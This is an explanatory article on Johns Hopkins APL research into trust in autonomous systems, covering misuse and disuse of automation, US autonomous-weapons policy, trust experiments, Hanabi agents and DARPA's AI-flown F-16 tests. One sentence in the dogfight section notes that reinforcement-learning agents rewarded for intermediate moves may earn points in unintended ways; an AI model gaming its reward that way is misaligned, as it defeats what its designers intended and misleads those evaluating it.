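# Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory research on human-machine teaming and trust in autonomy

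## The laboratory and the problem of trusting autonomous systems

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) is a nonprofit research and engineering center of Johns Hopkins University, located in Laurel, Maryland. It works mainly for the US government, especially the military. Some of its researchers study human-machine teaming, in which people and autonomous machines work on a shared task and each depends on what the other does. The machines include aircraft that fly themselves in mock dogfights and ground robots that work beside soldiers, medics and bomb-disposal technicians. APL builds such machines and has published theory and experiments on how people come to trust them.

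The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) is a University-Affiliated Research Center, a Department of Defense status for university laboratories it wants to keep available for long-term technical work. Its first well-known product was the proximity fuze of the Second World War, which detonated a shell as it neared its target. The laboratory's *APL Artificial Intelligence Technology Roadmap* (2020) counts the fuze as an early intelligent system because it sensed its surroundings and "decided" when to go off. In *Future Defining Innovations*, an article by APL staff on trustworthy autonomy, Llorens, Hahn and colleagues (2021) describe later work for NASA and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research. They also describe a project with the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center after Hurricane Dorian in 2019, for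 which APL wrote software to find flooding and blocked roads in overhead images.

Several parts of APL do research on autonomy and trust. The Intelligent Systems Center, which APL set up in 2015, combines work on AI, robotics and applied neuroscience. The Research and Exploratory Development Department does earlier-stage research, including work on robots and how people interact with them. The Institute for Assured Autonomy, which APL shares with the rest of the university, covers policy and governance as well as engineering.

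APL builds systems for the sponsors who fund its research and has spent decades testing and evaluating systems for government programs. Only part of its work is public, and much of that appears in the laboratory's own journal, the *Johns Hopkins APL Technical Digest*. Readers can check the reasoning in these articles, but because they cannot see classified projects or unreported trials, they can learn little from published successes about how often the systems fail.

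### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

An invented example shows the problem this research tries to solve. An operator watches video from a drone while a software aid labels each vehicle as military or civilian. The aid is right 90% of the time in clear weather and 60% in blowing dust. Without the aid, the operator is right 80% of the time in clear weather and 70% in dust. Over a deployment, the operator sees 100 vehicles in each kind of weather.

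| What the operator does | Right in clear weather | Right in dust | Right out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Always accepts the aid's label | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Accepts the label in clear weather, ignores it in dust | 90 | 70 | 160 |
| Ignores the label in clear weather, accepts it in dust | 80 | 60 | 140 |

An operator who always accepts the label does no better than one who switches the aid off. The aid helps only operators who know when to use it. The worst result, 140, is worse than having no aid, and the behavior behind it is plausible because people have most reason to rely on a machine when they cannot see well themselves, which in this case is when the machine performs worst.

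The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave these errors their usual names, misuse and disuse, in *Humans and Automation* (1997). Neither term implies bad intent. Misuse is relying on automation too much, such as accepting the label in dust, and disuse is relying on it too little, such as ignoring the label in clear weather.

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See tied both errors to trust. Trust that exceeds what the machine can do leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of it leads to disuse. Calibrated trust matches what the machine can do in the situation at hand. An operator who has learned only that the aid is right 75% of the time overall cannot choose well when to rely on it, because its accuracy differs between the two kinds of weather. Lee and See called this poor resolution, meaning that large changes in what the machine can do produce little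 change in how far the person trusts it.

The table treats all mistakes alike, but a real operator could not. If the aid labels a family's truck as military, civilians may be killed. If it labels an armored vehicle as civilian, the operator's own side is in danger. An operator might therefore reasonably accept the label "civilian" on weaker evidence than the label "military", or the reverse, depending on what follows from the label.

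Trust in a machine can also differ from reliance on it. Trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to the machine's unpredictable actions, and reliance is what the person leaves to the machine. An observer can count reliance but can't observe trust directly. A tired operator with forty vehicles on the screen may accept every label from the machine without trusting it at all. Partly for reasons like this, some APL researchers have proposed speaking of reliance instead of trust.

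Trust also depends on the person using the machine. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a review for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides trust in technology into dispositional, situational and learned trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which varies with age, personality and culture. Situational trust depends on the setting, and learned trust on experience with the system. The evidence on culture is mixed. In one survey of 18,000 adults cited in the review, 70% of respondents in China and 25% in the United States said they trusted AI, but an earlier study of attitudes toward robots found that Americans were the most positive.

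Konaev and her co-authors also found that few US military research programs on autonomy or AI studied trust in human-machine teams directly. Most tried to "build trust into the system" by making it more reliable or easier to understand. The review calls such engineering necessary but not sufficient, and the invented example illustrates why. Suppose a software update raised the aid's accuracy in dust from 60% to 75%. The operator should now accept its labels in all weather, but an operator who didn't know about the improvement would keep ignoring them in dust.

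### Explaining a machine to its operator

People can adjust their reliance on a machine only if they can tell when it is likely to fail. Llorens and colleagues point out that people think of conditions in terms such as "day" and "night", while a machine receives a statistical spread of sensor readings. People can see dust, but a haze they barely notice may push those readings well outside the machine's training data.

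Explainability, in this setting, means a system's ability to tell its operator what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a scheme for this, the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model. It builds on the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person has to perceive what is going on, understand it and foresee what comes next. The model has a level of information to support each of these. For the drone operator they might look like this:

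- **Level 1, current actions and plans:** the screen shows that the aid has labeled a vehicle as military and will keep the camera on it.
- **Level 2, reasoning:** the screen shows what led to the label, such as a long barrel and a hot engine, and that dust hides half the vehicle.
- **Level 3, predicted outcomes:** the screen shows how likely the label is to be right in this weather, and that a lower pass would probably give a clear view within two minutes.

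Konaev and colleagues give the example of a soldier driving a truck in a convoy with self-driving trucks. The soldier needs to know what those trucks will do if they meet an obstacle, which is Level 3 information. Developers have to plan for this from the start so that the driver can ask the system a "what if" question and get an answer in ordinary language.

Level 2 is hard to supply accurately when the machine is a neural network, a program that learns its own rules from examples. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory conceded in its roadmap that how a trained network reaches its performance was "still something of a mystery". The reasons on the screen may therefore be plausible but have little to do with how the network produced the label, and plausible reasons can increase reliance even when the label is wrong. Explanations also take time to read. For the drone operator,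 one accurate figure ("about 60% in dust") would probably be more useful than a list of visual features, provided that somebody had tested the aid in dust.

### What US policy requires

The main US rule on human judgment over the use of force is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023) replaced that version on January 25, 2023, and covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons.

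Garamone (2023) reported for the Pentagon in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the directive requires designers to build such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires the people who authorize, direct or operate the weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, weapon safety rules and the rules of engagement.

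The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and the 2012 version did not require a "human in the loop". According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, that phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy. Anyone in the department who wanted to develop an autonomous weapon had to pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption.

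Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, written in July 2026, explains the directive's categories. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised weapon can do the same while a person watches and can stop it. If the drone operator's aid fed a missile that struck only what the operator had chosen, it would be part of a semi-autonomous weapon, even if the operator accepted every label in a dust storm. The operator would formally have selected each target, but the software would have done most of the selecting. The categories are based on who has the authority to choose, so misuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense can make that authority nominal without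 changing the category.

No official text defines an "appropriate" level of judgment. US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. This makes sense, since even the invented aid needs different amounts of human checking in different weather. But Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic objects in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that the standard is unclear and that high-level officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The Pentagon has also said little about which weapons go through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Without knowing which weapons were reviewed, outsiders can hardly judge whether the flexible standard has ever stopped one.

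On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the use of AI in national security. It gave the secretary of war, the administration's title for the secretary of defense, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and called for a review every year after that. The update is to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum also requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It does not use the words "human judgment". A person still has to notice that a system is wrong before correcting it, so the problem of calibrated trust remains.

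A week later Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit those risks if the revision compressed testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over force. The 90-day deadline passed on September 3, 2026, and it is not clear whether the Pentagon met it or has issued the update since.

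The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defense bill, finished by the Senate Armed Services Committee on June 10, that would write the human-judgment requirement into law and partly define it. Systems would have to allow supervision, let operators intervene or take manual control, give them adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. Monitoring data resembles Level 1 of the Army researchers' model, and the logic behind a target resembles Level 2, although a record helps investigators afterward and an operator needs the information beforehand. The draft would also have the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the department had asked to cut by two-thirds, check that weapons work as expected under realistic conditions.

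Time may matter as much as information. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI shortens the time people have to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An operator with perfectly calibrated trust knows that the aid performs poorly in dust, but that knowledge doesn't help if the operator has only two seconds to look at the vehicle.

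### The aims APL set itself

In a 2021 article, Llorens and colleagues start from the premise that no system is fully autonomous and that someone always delegates decisions to the machine, within limits. They warn that it is dangerous to delegate tasks a machine cannot do reliably and wasteful to withhold tasks it would do better. They want machines to share a picture of the situation with their human teammates and take account of those people's intentions and abilities. They also want to give military operators a working idea of how a system will perform as conditions change, which they call an "enduring challenge".

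Most of the means they list are technical. APL was working on onboard watchdogs, which monitor a system while it runs, on simulations that carry over better to the real world, and on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish what software can and cannot do. They add that law, ethics and policy must account for the technology's capabilities and limits. Their article states goals and reports no experiment on operators.

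In its 2020 roadmap, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) defined trust much as Lee and See would, as an "appropriately calibrated level of confidence" that a system will perform as designed and ethically. But APL also envisions systems that find novel solutions from high-level guidance alone, and it accepts that some of their behavior will be emergent, arising from the system's workings without anyone having designed it. People learn when to rely on a machine largely by seeing it do the same thing under the same conditions, so they can learn less from the past behavior of a more inventive machine.

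## What trust in a machine means, and an experiment to measure it

APL's fullest account of trust in machines comes from Ariel Greenberg, a researcher at its Intelligent Systems Center, and Julie Marble, a cognitive psychologist who led APL research on human-machine teaming. In *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023), they argue that engineers borrowed the word "trust" from relationships between people but lost the part of its meaning that involves vulnerability. Someone who says "I trust the machine to fold my laundry" may mean only that they expect it to work, but Greenberg and Marble count this as trust only if the person accepts the consequences if the machine ruins their shirts.

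### Trust, reliability and reliance

Trust between people rests on a belief in the other person's ability, benevolence and integrity. If it rests mainly on benevolence or integrity, poor performance alone does little damage to it. A soldier can go on trusting a comrade who misses a shot. Greenberg and Marble argue that a machine has no benevolence or integrity beyond what its designers bring to it, and that its "ability" is only reliability, meaning predictable performance. Because a machine also has nothing to lose, they would reserve acts of judgment for people, who can be harmed and feel responsible for harming others.

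They also doubt the usual ways of measuring trust. Questionnaires tend to capture how likeable a robot is. Behavior can also mislead, as when an overloaded drone operator accepts every label. Researchers have not established reliable bodily signs of trust even between people.

Greenberg and Marble therefore recommend replacing trust calibration with reliance calibration, which compares how reliable a person thinks a machine is with how reliable it has proved to be. Researchers can make this comparison without deciding whether the person "trusts" the machine. If the drone operator thinks the aid is right 75% of the time in dust, but tests show it is right 60% of the time, the operator's estimate is 15 percentage points too high.

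This is easier to measure, but despite its name it compares a belief with a test result and leaves out what the operator does. To include that, researchers would also have to record which labels the operator accepts.

The result also depends on what the testers count as success. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, gives the example of a targeting system that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles but does not account for nearby civilians. A system that holds back when civilians are present would strike less reliably but might be better to use. Wood, who is not an APL researcher, follows the work of Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people use "trust" to cover four qualities: being reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. Reliance calibration can handle Wood's example only if the tests count strikes that should not have happened as failures.

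### The argument about 99.9% reliability

Greenberg and Marble also use the psychology of learning to argue that very high reliability can be bad for trust. An animal that got food every time it pressed a lever soon stops pressing once the food stops, while an animal that got food only some of the time keeps pressing for much longer. If each success of a machine works like a reward, people's trust in a machine that is 99.9% reliable can disappear at its first failure. Greenberg and Marble conclude that people will trust a machine more if they understand when, how and why it fails, even if it is less than 99.9% reliable.

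One weakness of the comparison is that the reward in the learning experiments stops for good, whereas a machine that is 99.9% reliable will almost certainly work on the next try, so trust can recover. There is evidence that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, but Greenberg and Marble attribute this to perceived reliability, and they report no experiment comparing a 99.9% reliable machine with a worse one.

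Taken literally, the argument would favor machines that fail often and unpredictably, because their users would keep trusting them longest after they stopped working. Slot machines keep people playing in much the same way. Continuing to trust a weapon after repeated failures may be misuse.

Suppose the drone operator's aid has labeled 1,000 vehicles, two of them in dust, and its only mistake was on one of those two. It has been right 99.9% of the time overall, but on only one of two vehicles in dust. It would be sensible for the operator to start checking every label in dust, but an overreaction to switch the aid off in all weather.

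The advice to teach people how a machine fails is still good, for a simpler reason. At 99.9% reliability, an operator has about a 37% chance of seeing no failure in 1,000 uses. Many operators would have to learn about the problem with dust from somebody else. That knowledge should lower their trust in the aid when there is dust, so "higher levels of trust" is the wrong goal.

### Control and handoffs

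Control is the main way people protect themselves from what others might do. Greenberg and Marble point out that controlling a machine more closely makes it less independent, and they think this "squarely eliminates the opportunity for trust". They object to an experiment in which people reported more trust in a robot they controlled, and question what it measured if trust is a willingness to be vulnerable.

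Yet they also quote, as an example of reducing vulnerability, design guidelines by McDermott and colleagues that call for a great deal of control. Under these guidelines, the operator must be able to redirect the machine when the situation changes or when the operator has information the machine lacks, and to override it and take partial or full manual control. The machine must never remove the operator from command. The guidelines require this control because people are ultimately accountable for how the system performs.

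The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because an operator who can override the machine but leaves it alone is still vulnerable to whatever it does before they can react. Where control and trust do conflict in a weapon, control matters more, because human judgment over force requires that a person can change what happens, which they can do without trusting the machine.

Greenberg and Marble are more specific about handoffs. Developers often have a machine return a task to a person when it can't continue, which assumes that the person has been following along. But the purpose of autonomy was to let that person do something else. A fair handoff has three conditions:

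- **Time:** the person can take in the situation, prepare and then carry out the task.
- **Information:** the person learns enough about the problem to deal with it.
- **Availability:** the person is free to take the task on.

To meet these conditions, the machine needs a model of its own limits and of what the person knows and is doing. It also has to ask for help often enough to avoid doing harm, but not so often that it becomes almost useless. Greenberg and Marble suggest that when nobody is ready to take over, the machine should alert the person and switch to a task it can do safely.

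They don't say how much time is enough. Suppose the drone operator needs five seconds to judge a vehicle, and rising dust makes the aid pass twelve vehicles to the operator at once. Judging them all would take a minute. If the decisions are due in 20 seconds, the operator can judge four vehicles and has to guess about the other eight, but all twelve will be recorded as human decisions.

### ESCAPE with PARTNER

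A few years before that article, Marble and Greenberg had tried to measure trust in a laboratory. *ESCAPE with PARTNER* (Marble, Greenberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a virtual-reality game in which two players have to help each other escape from a room. Earlier trust experiments often had people invest money that the experimenter had given them, and Greenberg and Marble doubted that losing it made anyone feel truly vulnerable. An ethics board would not let researchers put people at risk of a real fall, but a fall in virtual reality feels unpleasant and does no harm.

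The players used levers, platforms and beams to reach an exit that opened only when both players were at it. At each decision point, one player had to do something risky while the other made it possible. In one case, the first player jumped between platforms that stayed in place only while the second stood on a lever. Acid slowly covered the floor around the lever. The second player could jump to safety at any time, but this would endanger the first.

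The researchers recruited 31 APL employees who enjoyed video games and had played *Portal 2*, a puzzle game. They lost the data from three to software problems, which left 28. Each participant had seven minutes for each of four puzzles and played two with a human and two with a bot. The human partner was always the same experienced gamer, who sat in another room and followed a partial script to avoid playing much better than the bot. The bot followed fixed rules and had complete information about the puzzle. Partners could communicate only by pointing and using signals in the game. Participants knew that they would play with both kinds of partner, but not which was which.

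The researchers asked participants three times which kind of partner they wanted. After the first two times, they assigned a partner regardless of the answer. The third time, they asked about a possible tiebreaker for first place.

| When participants chose | Share choosing a human | Approximate number out of 28 | Two-sided p-value against an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before puzzle 1 | 50% | 14 | 1.0 |
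| Before puzzle 3 | about 68% | 19 | 0.09 |
| For the tiebreaker | about 90% | 25 | 0.00003 |

Marble and colleagues report no significance tests, so the p-values here are calculated from their percentages. Each is the chance that 28 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed split. A 19 to 9 split, or a more uneven one, would happen by chance about 9% of the time, so it is weak evidence of a preference, while a 25 to 3 split would almost never happen by chance.

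After each puzzle, participants rated their partner from 1 to 7. Partners they took for bots averaged 4.14, and partners they took for humans averaged 4.8. But participants were poor at telling the two apart, and several thought they had played at least three puzzles with a bot. On the two easier puzzles, participants scored higher when they believed their partner was a bot.

Marble and colleagues tentatively conclude that people need more than capability to trust a machine. Their reason is that participants came to prefer the human partner although the bot performed equally well, but the results don't establish that it did. Scores on the easier puzzles were slightly higher with the human, and the person who played the human partner could also take control of the bot when it needed help. This made some of the "bot" rounds partly human, but the article does not say how often it happened.

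The ratings may also mislead because participants had to guess who their partner was and may have decided that a clumsy one must be a bot. In that case, the low rating led to the bot label. The article also doesn't show how much the ratings varied, so the gap of 0.66 could be due to chance.

The strongest result, the tiebreaker choice, was hypothetical. It came after puzzle 3, which only one participant escaped, and after the researchers had told every participant that they were in first place. Participants were choosing a partner to help them win a contest, and they could have wanted a human for reasons that have little to do with trust, such as enjoying the company. Which player took the risky job would have been a better measure of trust. Greenberg and Marble later wrote that they had designed the game to examine this, but the 2020 article covers only ratings and choices of partner.

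Marble and colleagues rightly call their data "merely preliminary". They found that a group of game-playing employees at a laboratory that builds autonomous machines preferred the idea of a human partner, but the experiment can't establish how soldiers would rely on a machine whose failures could kill them.

### The follow-up work and the Hanabi project

Marble said in an undated AFCEA interview, *Teaching a Computer To Read Your Mind*, that she had passed the game on to the Naval Postgraduate School for further experiments. APL had also built PARTI, a flat-screen version for teams of three with a more capable bot, and planned to test it on people in the year of the interview. *Platforms for Assessing Relationships*, a 2021 book chapter by Marble, Greenberg and others, describes both games, but its abstract mentions data only from a "limited initial pilot" of the first. It is unclear whether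 anyone has published results from PARTI or from the Naval Postgraduate School.

APL published results from a project on Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and they can give only a limited number of hints about color or rank. Programs that train by playing with copies of themselves can get close to the perfect score of 25, but they often develop private conventions that a human partner can't follow.

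In 2021 APL held an internal contest for programs that could play Hanabi with strangers. Seven programs each played two games with each of 21 people. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes the winner, Cyclone, which averaged 16.5 points, about four more than the program Kantack calls the previous champion at playing with people. Pairs of humans on one Hanabi website averaged 17.

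Cyclone weighs twelve factors that people consider when they play, such as whether a card is safe to discard. For each possible move, it multiplies the chance of each event by a weight and adds up the results. If playing a playable card is worth 1 and a safe discard is worth 0.1, playing a card with a 50% chance of being playable scores 0.5. Discarding a card that is certain to be safe scores only 0.1, so Cyclone plays the first card.

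Kantack fitted the weights to 376 of his own decisions, which produced a program that chose the same move as he did 64% of the time. He then trained Cyclone with that program as its partner. Cyclone learned to discard more often so that the human could discard less, and to put more weight on getting its partner to play the right cards. Kantack suggests that Cyclone may be a better partner than a human, but that comparison involved only two human players. He reports scores but not whether people trusted Cyclone or liked playing with it.

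Siu, Peña and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, another military research center, measured both in 2021. For *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, they had 29 people play three games with each of two programs. One followed hand-written rules, and the other, Other-Play, had learned by trial and error to play with unfamiliar partners. Scores with the two programs did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but participants trusted the rule-based program more, understood it better and preferred it. Experienced players were especially negative about Other-Play. One of them scored 57 points over three games with Other-Play and 28 with the rule-based program, yet preferred the rule-based program as strongly as the scale allowed. A military operator who made the same choice would be committing disuse by giving up the better machine.

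*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment in which 241 participants rated some learned programs above rule-based ones. A program's score only weakly predicted whether people preferred it, so Cyclone's 16.5 points are weak evidence of whether its partners would choose to play with it again.

### Whether explanations produce trust

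Ross Allen, one of the Lincoln Laboratory researchers, told the laboratory that if the program could explain a strange move, people would come to trust it "even though we didn't change the underlying decision making". This would be useful if people were rejecting a good program because they misunderstood it. But if the program were bad, the explanation would raise trust without improving the program.

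In 2020, Marble and colleagues doubted that people need to see a teammate's reasoning to trust that teammate. They noted that the Army researchers' transparency model includes a level for reasoning, though nobody can see what a human teammate is thinking either. Greenberg and Marble later wrote that knowing how the surroundings affect what a machine can do is more important than knowing how it reaches its decisions. For the drone operator, this means knowing that dust lowers the aid's accuracy. But they also wrote in the same article that assurance of an autonomous system should rest on understandable reasons for its actions.

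Wood argues that trust doesn't require transparency. People can find an opaque system capable and reliable if it passes enough tests, and an explanation helps only those who already trust the system and believe the explanation. A system that gives wrong explanations may lose more trust than one that gives none. Wood thinks trust comes mostly from familiarity, and proposes that soldiers treat autonomous systems as handlers treat dogs. A handler can't see into a dog's mind but, after working with it for a long time, learns when it is likely to misbehave.

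The comparison makes clear that the handler is responsible for what happens, but familiarity can also make people overconfident, so that their trust is poorly calibrated. Wood concedes in a footnote that pet owners often trust their animals more than people with more technical knowledge do, but are not always as good at predicting the animals' behavior. A software update can also make a handler's experience with a machine out of date.

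APL researchers have tried a different kind of explanation, which they call instruction. While building the Hanabi program, Kantack, Cohen and colleagues noticed that people described their own strategies inaccurately (*Instructive artificial intelligence (AI) for human training, assistance, and explainability*, 2021). Telling a player that the ideal weight for safe discards is 0.8 is little help if the player doesn't know what weight they already use. So they had software infer a player's weights from their moves and recommend changes, such as "value A more, and value B less".

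According to their abstract, the technique improves human performance, but the experiment had no human learners. They took a copy of a Hanabi program, raised its weight for safe discards from 0.8 to 10, and had it apply the software's corrections to itself. After 40 rounds it agreed with 68% of the recorded human decisions. A program applies a correction exactly, while a person has to understand it, remember it and use it under pressure. It is not clear whether APL has tested any kind of explanation on military operators.

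## AI-flown fighter aircraft, from simulated dogfights to test flights

DARPA started the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program in 2019 to increase pilots' trust in AI that flies fighter aircraft. As the test problem, DARPA chose the dogfight, in which pilots fight close enough to see each other's aircraft. APL ran the opening competition in simulation and later wrote the software that lets AI agents, programs that choose an aircraft's maneuvers, fly a real F-16.

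DARPA's page on its ACE program describes the future pilot as a mission commander who directs several uncrewed aircraft from one cockpit. The pilot could set strategy and choose targets and weapons while the software handled maneuvers and tactics.

In principle, this leaves human judgment over force with the pilot, but fighter pilots aim a gun by pointing the whole aircraft, so whoever controls the maneuvers also does most of the aiming. DARPA's page doesn't specify who would decide to fire. If the pilot only picked the enemy aircraft, the weapon would still count as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09.

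ACE's results concern how well the software fights, how safely it flies, and whether pilots trust it as much as its performance warrants. Pilots could still rely too much or too little on software that fights well and flies safely.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

ACE began with a competition, the AlphaDogfight Trials, to find out whether AI could learn close-range air combat. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White et al., 2022), an article by APL staff, describes how the laboratory built the simulation. Two aircraft fought at a time, and an open-source program, JSBSim, calculated how each one flew. The simulation ran faster than real time, so agents could practice many fights.

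APL also built opponents of increasing difficulty for the competitors to train against:

| APL's agent | How it flew | What it stood for |
|---|---|---|
| Zombie | Straight and level at a fixed speed | A cruise missile |
| Rosie | Small changes of height and speed at set times | An aircraft in a simple turning fight |
| BUD FSM | Recognized the state of the fight and chose a scripted response | A novice pilot |
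| AlphaMav0 | Tactics it had learned by fighting copies of itself | An expert pilot |

AlphaMav0 learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards, while fighting its own earlier versions. APL's software picked the stronger versions more often, based on Elo ratings like those used to rank chess players, but kept some variety so that the agent would not learn to beat only one style. When the new version won often enough, the software stored a copy of it and started training the next.

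An agent scored only at the end of a fight gets little information about which moves helped. Designers can award points for good moves during the fight, but agents may then earn those points in ways nobody intended. APL instead started its agents on easier tasks and moved them toward the full fight as they improved.

DARPA chose eight teams, ranging from a university research institute to Lockheed Martin. Their agents fought APL's agents in November 2019 and January 2020, then fought each other in May 2020. In the August 2020 finals, Heron Systems, which was not a traditional defense contractor, beat Aurora Flight Sciences by 17 kills to 2 and Lockheed Martin by 16 to 4.

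Heron's agent then fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course, who flew wearing a virtual-reality headset. The agent won all five fights, which began from neutral positions at different altitudes. It was extremely accurate in head-on gun attacks and usually won when the two aircraft first met. Banger lasted longer only in the fifth fight, by maneuvering aggressively out of the plane in which the aircraft had been turning.

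If the two had been evenly matched, the agent would have won all five fights about 3% of the time, so the result is fairly good evidence that it was better than this pilot in this simulation. Five fights are too few to show how much better, because a pilot who won a fifth of the time, as Lockheed Martin's agent had in the final, would still lose five in a row about a third of the time.

DeMay and colleagues concede that the agents had "some unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information". The agents always had the exact position and motion of both aircraft, whereas a real aircraft has to estimate these from its sensors and can lose track of its opponent. APL designed the headset display to give Banger matching information, but he had to read it while flying. The agents' perfect information matters because accurate shooting, the skill that won the match, depends heavily on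 knowing the opponent's exact position.

DeMay and colleagues also call the results one way to build people's confidence in automated teammates. But a pilot who sees an agent win 5 to 0 learns nothing about when it is likely to lose. The four fights that Heron's agent lost to Lockheed Martin's would be more useful for calibrating trust.

### Test flights in the X-62A

The X-62A, or VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. AI agents from APL and three companies, EpiSci, PhysicsAI and Shield AI, flew it over several days in December 2022 against simulated opponents, using simulated weapons. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), there were no major problems, though the results differed in some ways from those in simulation. DARPA had planned to use small aircraft first but skipped that phase, which saved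 a year or more.

APL's main contribution to the flights was the ACE Distributed Operations Manager (ADOM), which connects each team's agent to the aircraft. "Without ADOM, the AI agents can't fly the X-62A," Mike Avera, the program's technical lead at APL, said in an APL press release. To build it, APL developed models of the simulated weapons, put training rules and safety protocols into the software, and set up communication links that kept the pilots and the ground team informed. Before flights, APL staff monitored the safety and training rules in the software to find problems. The press release doesn't list the rules or how often agents broke them in testing. APL also supplied some of the agents tested with its own software.

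In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. In *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) reports that the test team began with defensive maneuvers and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart.

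Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights. The aircraft also never broke the norms that human pilots follow for safe flight, according to a DARPA video cited in Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024).

The team's 21 test flights are good evidence that AI can fly such maneuvers safely under close supervision, but they reveal little about rare failures. Even if no flight had needed a takeover, software that needed one on an average of one flight in eight would have about a 6% chance of that result. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, sometimes within a day, so the early flights tested different software from the later ones. Colonel James Valpiani, who led the Test Pilot School, said there was no way yet to certify an aircraft controlled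 by machine learning.

Officials said that the agents "performed well in general" but withheld the number of wins and losses, citing national security. The strongest public evidence of the agents' fighting skill therefore still comes from simulation.

On May 2, 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the X-62A. Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that it reached more than 550 miles per hour while pursuing a crewed jet. Agents from APL and other teams controlled the aircraft during the flight, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *AI-Piloted Aviation*. Kendall was physically at risk, so the flight was an act of trust in Greenberg and Marble's sense. But one official's willingness to fly does not show whether a squadron's pilots would know when to take over.

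### Measuring pilots' trust

Other teams did most of the published research on trust in ACE. SoarTech, a software company, led the first phase, with the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory among its partners. In a typical test, the AI flew the dogfight while the pilot worked on a separate task as mission commander. Pilots who trusted the AI would presumably watch it less and spend more time on the other task.

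In a 2022 conference talk, *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, Taylor (2022) of SoarTech set out a way to define miscalibrated trust, which he took from the researchers Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada. It compares three probabilities:

- **P(auto):** the chance that the machine succeeds at the task.
- **P(man):** the chance that the person succeeds without the machine.
- **P(trust):** the person's estimate of P(auto).

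A pilot trusts the AI too much when the pilot's estimate of its chance of winning, P(trust), is higher than the pilot's own chance, P(man), but the AI's actual chance, P(auto), is lower than P(man). A pilot trusts it too little when P(trust) is lower than P(man) but P(auto) is higher. For example, if a pilot would win 60% of fights and the AI 75%, a pilot who puts the AI's chances at 50% trusts it too little. An estimate of 95% is also wrong, but the test doesn't count it as miscalibrated because the AI should be flying anyway. If the AI's chances then fall to 40% in an unfamiliar situation and the pilot still believes they are 95%, the pilot trusts it too much. Unlike Greenberg and Marble's reliance calibration, this definition accounts for how well the person would do alone.

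SoarTech built three displays to help pilots judge the AI. They showed whether the AI classified its position as offensive or defensive, its estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and the maneuver it was about to make. Pilots found the first display useful, though some wanted to see it only when the AI was on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to compute, and the maneuver warning did not fully work when pilots evaluated it. The AI updated its plans several times a second, too fast for a pilot to follow, so the displays had to smooth out the changes. Taylor noted that calibrating trust sometimes means telling pilots to trust the system less, which conflicts with ACE's stated aim of increasing trust.

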